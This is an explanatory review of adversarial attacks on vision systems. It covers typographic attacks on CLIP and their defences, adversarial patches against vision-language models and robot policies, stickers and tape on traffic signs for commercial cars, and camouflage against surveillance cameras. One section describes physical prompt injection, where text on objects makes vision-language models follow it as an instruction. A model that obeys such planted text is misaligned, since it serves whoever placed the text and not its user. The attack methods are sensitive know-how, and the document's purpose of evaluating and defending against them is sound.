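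As a defence, the researchers went through the heads in order of their text score and switched off those whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with a wrong word. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point, by which time they had switched off between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads. As an alternative, they left CLIP unchanged and used a separate text detector to find and blur the words. The table lists the models in order of size and gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP named the object correctly.

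| CLIP model | No added word | Wrong word added | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

The added word lowered the models' accuracy by between 23 and 37 points, and the drop did not shrink steadily as the models got larger. Switching off the heads recovered more than half of the loss in every case and changed accuracy on the ordinary pictures by less than a point. Switching them off also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading text had reduced that model's accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4.

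Switching off the heads also made CLIP worse at reading. Its accuracy on a word recognition test fell by roughly 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of words to choose from. Blurring the text was a stronger defence than switching off heads on all five models, but it requires running a text detector on every picture. The experiment with the heads is more useful as an explanation, because it identifies the parts of the network through which the written word affects the answer.

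Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled photographs. They broke down each head's output into many simpler features and looked at which pictures activated each one. An object feature might respond to similar-looking pictures of Siamese cats, while a text feature responds to pictures that have little in common except similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The researchers then suppressed the heads whose features were mostly text features.

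Suppressing certain attention heads in five CLIP models raised their average accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with handwritten notes from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 1.0 point, and by 2.9 points in the worst-affected model. A more selective version suppressed a head only when it responded unusually strongly to a given picture. This version reached 76.8 per cent on the photographs with notes and lost only 0.2 points on ordinary pictures.

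So in many of these pictures, the network still had enough evidence to name the object, but the output of a few heads outweighed it. PatchGuard's deletion of the strongest region supported a similar conclusion about patches. People can read the label on an apple and disregard it when naming the object. These CLIP models name objects better because less information about the word reaches their output, which also makes them worse at reading.

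### Text as evidence and text as an instruction

Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may be less effective for large vision-language models. It keeps text out of the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the tokens for individual squares of the image, which gives a written word another way to influence the reply.

Unlike CLIP, these models can also follow a written word as an instruction. A prompt injection is text in the material given to a model that the model obeys as if the user had written it. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text on ordinary objects can have this effect. They assumed an attacker with no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of what the user would ask. In simulated environments, the attack succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of cases across ten models, on tasks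 that included answering questions, planning and navigation. With a camera on a real ground vehicle, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, even when the distance and lighting varied or motion blurred the image.

The label on the apple is false evidence about what the object is. An instruction changes the task the model carries out, so it needn't give any evidence about the scene. A model could identify every object and read the text correctly, yet still give the user a wrong answer because it followed the text. Its mistake would be to treat the text as coming from someone entitled to give instructions. Ling and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model may treat any text it sees as a command without checking where it came from.

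The success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable, and the remedies differ. Giving written words less weight makes sense for a classifier that only has to name objects. A navigation assistant has to read shop signs, so it can't disregard all text. It needs to treat a sign as information about the shop and the user's question as the thing to answer. People routinely make this distinction. Someone asked for directions who sees a notice on the wall knows it came from whoever put it up, and can judge whether it matters. Better reading alone won't protect a model, and could make it more vulnerable if it also follows instructions more readily.

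### Meaningless patterns and text answers

Patterns with no readable content can also change the answers of vision-language models. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, searched for such patterns using only the text that a model returns. They divided each picture into 49 equal regions and blacked out one at a time to see which changed the answer's meaning most. Then they added noise to the most sensitive region and tried many random variations, keeping the direction of change that moved the answer towards a chosen text. If that wasn't enough, they moved on to the next most sensitive region, using up to four in total, or about 8 per cent of the picture.

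Most of the experiments let each pixel value change by at most 16 steps out of 255. The patterns are local, but this limit makes them fairly faint and less visible than a toaster sticker. They are better evidence of where these models are sensitive than of how models weigh a cue that people can plainly see.

The main tests used four models from 2023, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Ai and colleagues scored each answer by how similar its meaning was to the target "Unknown", with 1 for a perfect match. Ordinary answers scored between 0.37 and 0.52, and answers to the altered pictures scored between 0.80 and 0.88. These scores measure similarity, not how often the attack worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it scored above 0.8, and the averages for two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, fell just short, at 0.76 and 0.77. Much newer models have since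 replaced all six.

Hiding part of the picture doesn't explain the result, because blacking out the chosen regions without adding noise gave similarities to the target of only 0.46 to 0.48 on three of the models, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the noise. The choice of region also mattered, since noise in randomly ordered regions scored only about 0.67 to 0.74. A single pattern for all pictures was less effective and took more attempts to find. The researchers attributed this to the sensitive regions being in different places in different pictures. They tested the patterns only digitally.

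### Patterns that disrupt robots

A random patch made OpenVLA, the robot-control model, fail more of its tasks, and an ordinary picture can do the same. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches by altering ordinary pictures with an image generator that keeps them looking natural. They designed the patches to push a robot towards a movement of their choice, and tested them on OpenVLA and a second model, π0-FAST.

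With no patch, the attack's measured success rate on OpenVLA was 23.5 per cent. This matches OpenVLA's usual failure rate on these simulated tasks, so "success" seems to mean a failed task and not necessarily the movement the attacker chose. An ordinary, unaltered picture raised the rate to 39.5 per cent, and patches made with access to the model's internals raised it to 100 per cent. Patches made only by observing the robot's planned movements reached 86.0 per cent when the researchers made them on a model trained in simulation, and 79.3 per cent when they used one trained on recordings of real robots. An older method, adapted to work without access to the internals, reached 42.3 and 39.3 per cent respectively, about the same as the ordinary picture.

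The ordinary picture is a control for how much of the failure comes from putting something unfamiliar in view. A person picking up a cup would barely notice a picture lying beside it. For OpenVLA, the picture accounted for 16 of the 76.5 points that the strongest patch added to the failure rate.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested whether one patch could disrupt several different robot models, or policies. The patch was a 25-centimetre square on the table under one of the objects the robot had to handle. The researchers had full access to one policy, FastWAM, and searched for colours that changed its internal state as much as possible just before it produced a movement, without specifying any particular wrong movement. The search also accounted for how the patch would look from the robot's two cameras and when objects partly covered it.

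The patch was made on ten long, multi-step tasks from a simulated benchmark, then used unchanged on four other policies and on three other groups of tasks, which vary the arrangement of objects, the objects themselves or the goal. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each policy completed. The first two columns are averages over all four groups, and the rest are for whichever of two versions of the patch was more effective on average across the policies.

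| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Long tasks | New objects | New arrangements | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used in the search) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 11 | 8 | 49 | 62 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 19 | 16 | 63 | 49 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 10 | 7 | 74 | 64 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 10 | 36 | 80 | 74 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 33 |

The patch transferred well between policies on the long tasks and on those with new objects, but was much less effective on new arrangements and new goals. On new arrangements, FastWAM itself completed 49 per cent of tasks with this patch and 58 per cent with the other version, compared with 55 per cent with a random patch. The kind of task therefore limited the patch's effect more than the change of policy did. All five policies had presumably been trained on the same simulated scenes, which may have made transfer between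 them easier than it would be between robots in different workplaces.

Six of the long tasks involved moving two objects. For these, Liu and colleagues moved the same patch from under the first object to under the second without changing its colours. The five policies together then completed 7 of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly, and videos showed that most failures happened while it was handling the second. With patches made by four earlier methods in the same position, the policies completed between 11 and 47 per cent of attempts, so the patch's position alone did not explain the low completion rate.

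This makes it unlikely that the patch overwhelms the whole scene, as a pattern that captures a transformer's attention might. The patch was in the robot's view throughout, and the robot still dealt with the first object. Some of the difference might come from the order of events, since a disturbance that builds up over time would also spoil the later step more often. But position also mattered in a separate test. The policies completed between 50 and 91 per cent of tasks when the same patch lay at three fixed places on the table, chosen without regard to the objects, compared with 26 to 50 per cent when it lay under an object. The policies seem to use the surface around an object as evidence about how to handle it. A person reaching for a cup also looks at the surface under it, but only a few properties of that surface, such as whether it is level or slippery, affect how they pick the cup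 up.

Printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot, so the effect does not depend on the simulator's graphics.

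## Tests on driving systems and surveillance cameras

A car's camera takes dozens of pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches. The car's software may combine them, compare them with a map or data from another sensor, and apply rules about when a sign matters. A patch that misleads the image model in half of the pictures could therefore leave the car's behaviour unchanged or change it on every approach.

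### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of stickers against the traffic-sign recognition in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. As agreed with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which four, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

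The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed their stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and three published methods, one of which extends the original stop-sign stickers to detectors. All the stickers were meant to hide a sign from the car. The researchers tested 30 combinations of method, detector, car and type of sign, driving each three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in bright sun. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign at the point where a driver would need it.

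When no stickers were used, the cars displayed every sign in every run. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when attacks were transferred to other models. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial car.

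Both successes were against stop signs, on the car that recognised both types of sign. One used the extended sticker method, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9 per cent. This method worked when the researchers generated the pattern using Faster R-CNN but failed when they used YOLOv5, while the other successful method worked only with YOLOv5. The same car still displayed the speed-limit sign under every attack. A sticker can therefore reliably make a commercially available car miss a stop sign, but published transfer rates predicted poorly which sticker would work.

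Wang and colleagues did not test plain stickers, so covering part of the sign may explain some of the effect. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because four other stickered stop signs had no effect on the same car. Maps can't explain the failed attacks, since no map would include signs the researchers had just put up on a roof.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, much as a driver remembers a stop sign after a lorry blocks the view. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

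This memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose that a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack works on each with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, but to fake a sign it has to work only once:

hiding: xᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If a patch has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the detector in each of five independent frames, it has a 3.1 per cent chance of hiding an object in all five and a 96.9 per cent chance of making a false object appear in at least one. The usual laboratory measure, the average success rate over frames, would be 50 per cent for both.

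Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to stop signs photographed from up to 30 metres away, using the detectors they had made the stickers for. The sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10.0 per cent at 5 to 10 metres. Its average fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent when the calculation included memory. The same change lowered another method's average from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent.

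Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks on the cars failed. The one car without it still detected the stop sign under all six attacks, so those patterns probably didn't transfer. The car that missed stop signs did have memory, so the two successful stickers must have worked throughout the approach.

The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 it takes less than four, so the system has far fewer chances to detect the sign. The formula may also underestimate how often a sign stays hidden, because it treats each chance to detect it as independent. Successive views of a sign look alike, so a sticker that works in one is more likely to work in the next.

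### Tape on a speed-limit sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using printed signs with alterations designed to be hard for people to notice. In the best-known test, a year later, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck about two inches of black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla then read the sign as 85.

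According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the misreading happened in 25 of 43 trials, or 58 per cent. After a misreading, the cruise control set the wrong target speed every time the driver switched it on by double-tapping a lever, and only then. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 miles per hour. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not seem to make the error, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

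Commentators disagreed about how the altered digit looks to people. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had changed it. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Mobileye replies that such a change can also fool human drivers. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* says that any sober, sighted person would still read 35.

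McAfee's and Jalopnik's observations are compatible, because a person can overlook the tape and still read 35. Mobileye's claim is different, because a driver fooled by the sign would have to read 85. None of the three measured what people read, which would be easy to do by showing them the sign briefly and asking for the number.

Unlike the black and white blocks on the stop sign, the tape changes a feature that people also use to read the sign. The middle of the digit helps distinguish a 3 from an 8, and a longer bar there makes the 3 look slightly more like an 8. A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo Australia that regulators standardize the fonts on traffic signs, so developers of driver-assistance systems concentrate on harder problems. A classifier trained only on standard digits may never have needed to learn how much weight to give a stray line.

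People also know that a speed limit of 85 is very unusual, and that a road with a limit of 35 looks nothing like a road with a limit of 85. The cruise control accepted 85 without any such check. Mobileye said that the camera was meant to assist a human driver, and that autonomous cars would also use maps. If a map showed the correct limit, the system could use it to reject the camera's reading, much as a driver uses knowledge of the road.

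### Pedestrians in patterned shirts

A false stop sign has to affect the car for long enough to make it stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues studied this in the driving simulator CARLA in *Dynamic Deception* (2026). They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, chosen because its colour and shape resemble a stop sign's, and put the picture on pedestrians' shirts. They then removed the real stop sign from a junction and counted how often the car came to a complete stop while detecting a stop sign.

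One pedestrian with the whole picture on a shirt never made the car stop in ten runs, whether standing still or walking. The same picture worked on a signpost and on an unrealistically large pedestrian, so the shirt was too small. The researchers then split the picture between two pedestrians so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. The table shows results from ten runs for each condition, including the average number of times per run that the driving model reported a stop sign.

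| On the two shirts | Full stops, standing | Full stops, walking | Stop-sign reports, standing | Stop-sign reports, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 3 | 26.3 | 23.0 |
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 | 5 | 25.8 | 22.3 |

Walking alongside the car made a clear difference. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that this kept the pattern in view, so the car slowed repeatedly and was close to stopping when it reached the junction. The car may also have driven more cautiously because there were people beside the road.

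The evidence that the hidden pattern mattered is much weaker. With only ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance, and the ordinary flower produced just as many stop-sign reports. The pattern succeeded 32.57 per cent of the time on YOLOv5, the detector the researchers used to make it, compared with 0.66 per cent for the ordinary flower. Its advantage therefore seems to have largely disappeared on the driving model, which may have been responding mainly to something large, red and roughly round, features that people also see on a floral shirt but don't stop for.

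The driving model, Simlingo, also tended to report a stop sign at this junction, doing so six times per run even with no pedestrians there. The researchers chose it because it was the only one of 27 available driving models that reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on without them. Most of the others would presumably have been harder to stop with a false sign, but only because they often don't stop for real ones.

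### Size and distance on a small vehicle

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used the camera of a small experimental vehicle to measure how a patch's effect changes with distance. They made three patches with an image generator, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, and attached printed copies to a stop sign. They used plain white and black squares for comparison. The vehicle stood still while its detector, a small version of YOLOv5, scored the sign for 15 seconds.

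The table shows how much the largest patches changed the detector's confidence in "stop", on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is an average over three positions on the sign.

| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Three adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
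| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, the largest patches filled about 14 per cent of the picture. A plain square of that size lowered confidence at least two thirds as much as the adversarial patches did on average, so most of the effect came from covering the sign. The pattern mattered more for the smallest patches, which filled about 6 per cent of the picture at that distance. Adversarial patches of that size lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while plain squares did not lower it at all.

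From 0.90 metres, even the largest adversarial patches had almost no effect. The position of the patch on the sign also mattered, although the averages in the table don't show how much. D'Urso and colleagues measured only confidence, so we don't know whether the vehicle would have missed the sign. A drop from 0.78 to 0.42 would make it miss the sign only if the system's confidence threshold were between those values. If a moving vehicle remembered signs as the commercial cars do, a patch that works only at close range would also fail to hide the sign, because the vehicle would already have detected it from farther away.

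### A patterned Toyota and a licence-plate camera

People may want to use such patterns themselves to evade surveillance cameras. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern and driven past a camera made by Flock, a company whose systems read licence plates and identify vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes this as the first public test of his project, noRecognition, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective.

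The camera still recorded the car, but its software reportedly did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* notes that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the video channel which helped prepare the car, had not yet released its footage. Neither Carscoops nor Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports a response from Flock.

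The broader claims come from Swearingen alone. He says he ran about 31 million tests and his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. According to him, these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. A pattern that defeats an open-source program may still fail against the finished product, as the 28 failed attacks on commercial cars show. Jalopnik notes that Swearingen's material contains little explanation of how or why the patterns work.

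The reports describe no comparison with the same car unwrapped, or in an ordinary wrap with equally strong colours. Without one, a single missed detection is weak evidence that the pattern caused it, because these cameras also make errors without any attack. Jalopnik reports that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time by the town's own account, though failing to read a plate is not the same as failing to detect a car.

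If the result holds up, it would resemble that of the patches that hide people from detectors. Everyone at the conference could see a brightly coloured Toyota. But the pattern covered the whole car, so it replaced most of the car's normal surface and did not have to outweigh it from one small region.

### Stripes and distance

Some visible patterns mislead machines for a different reason. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how stripes and other repeated patterns disrupt stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is then

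Z = f × b / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

As an invented example, suppose f × b is 120 and a striped surface is 12 metres away, so each stripe shifts by 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the software can match a stripe with its neighbour on either side just as easily as with the correct stripe. A shift of 15 pixels would put the surface at 8 metres, and a shift of 5 would put it at 24. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system placed part of the vehicle too close, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

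The team found the same weakness in traditional algorithms and AI models. Traditional stereo matching doesn't learn from labelled photographs, so the error can't depend on a misleading association picked up in training. An ordinary fence can also cause the error without an attacker.

People can make a related mistake in the wallpaper illusion, when they match the wrong repeats of a pattern between their two eyes and see the wall at the wrong distance. When looking at a car, they usually have other cues to correct the error, such as the car's known size or its position on the road. Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, which is an irrelevant addition to the evidence, the stripes make the two pictures consistent with several distances, so a system that relies on stereo alone has no good basis for choosing between them. The Florida team's remedy for traditional algorithms is therefore to recognise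 repeated patterns and prevent the software from selecting a wrong match.

### Why laboratory rates can be too high or too low

Part of the early alarm about road signs came from an unusually vulnerable classifier. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) retested the small network design that Eykholt and colleagues had used for American signs. They made and printed new patterns for each network they tested, then moved a camera towards them. When trained on American signs, the small network gave the attacker's chosen answer 100 per cent of the time, while another specialised network trained on the same signs never gave it.

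The training data also affected how often attacks succeeded. When Pavlitska and colleagues trained the small network design on a larger German dataset, graffiti-like patterns succeeded only 1.71 per cent of the time, and more conspicuous ones 39.14 per cent. In digital tests, five general-purpose networks were mostly harder to mislead than the specialised ones, although two were still vulnerable.

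Artificial test pictures also inflate success rates. For *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 14,651 real traffic signs from street photographs and digitally added patches, adjusting each one to the angle and lighting of its sign. They compared these with the usual test, in which researchers put a patch on a standard drawing of a sign and paste the patched drawing into a scene. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or mislabeled it.

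On three ordinary detectors, a patch ten inches square succeeded on 57 to 89 per cent of the artificial signs but only 28 to 39 per cent of the real ones. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches, about the size used in several earlier road-sign attacks, succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of the artificial signs and 82 to 86 per cent of the real ones. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, success on real signs rose by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another, presumably because a digital patch at full brightness stands out more than a printed one in the shade.

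Hingun and colleagues found no clear relation between attack success on artificial signs and on real ones. The type of sign that was easiest to attack in one test was not necessarily the easiest in the other, so subtracting a fixed amount from the laboratory rate would not reliably give the rate on real signs.

Laboratory tests can also underestimate the problem. McAfee's own webcam-based classifier gave the wrong answer only with four stickers in particular places, while the Tesla's camera did so with a single strip of tape. Averaging results over frames understates the danger of false signs for cars that keep detections in memory. For one published method, Wang and colleagues estimated that false stop signs would succeed 64.2 per cent of the time on detectors not used to make them, compared with 12.4 per cent for hiding real ones, even though hiding had the higher average over frames. They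 calculated these figures from public detectors and did not show the four cars false signs made with these methods.
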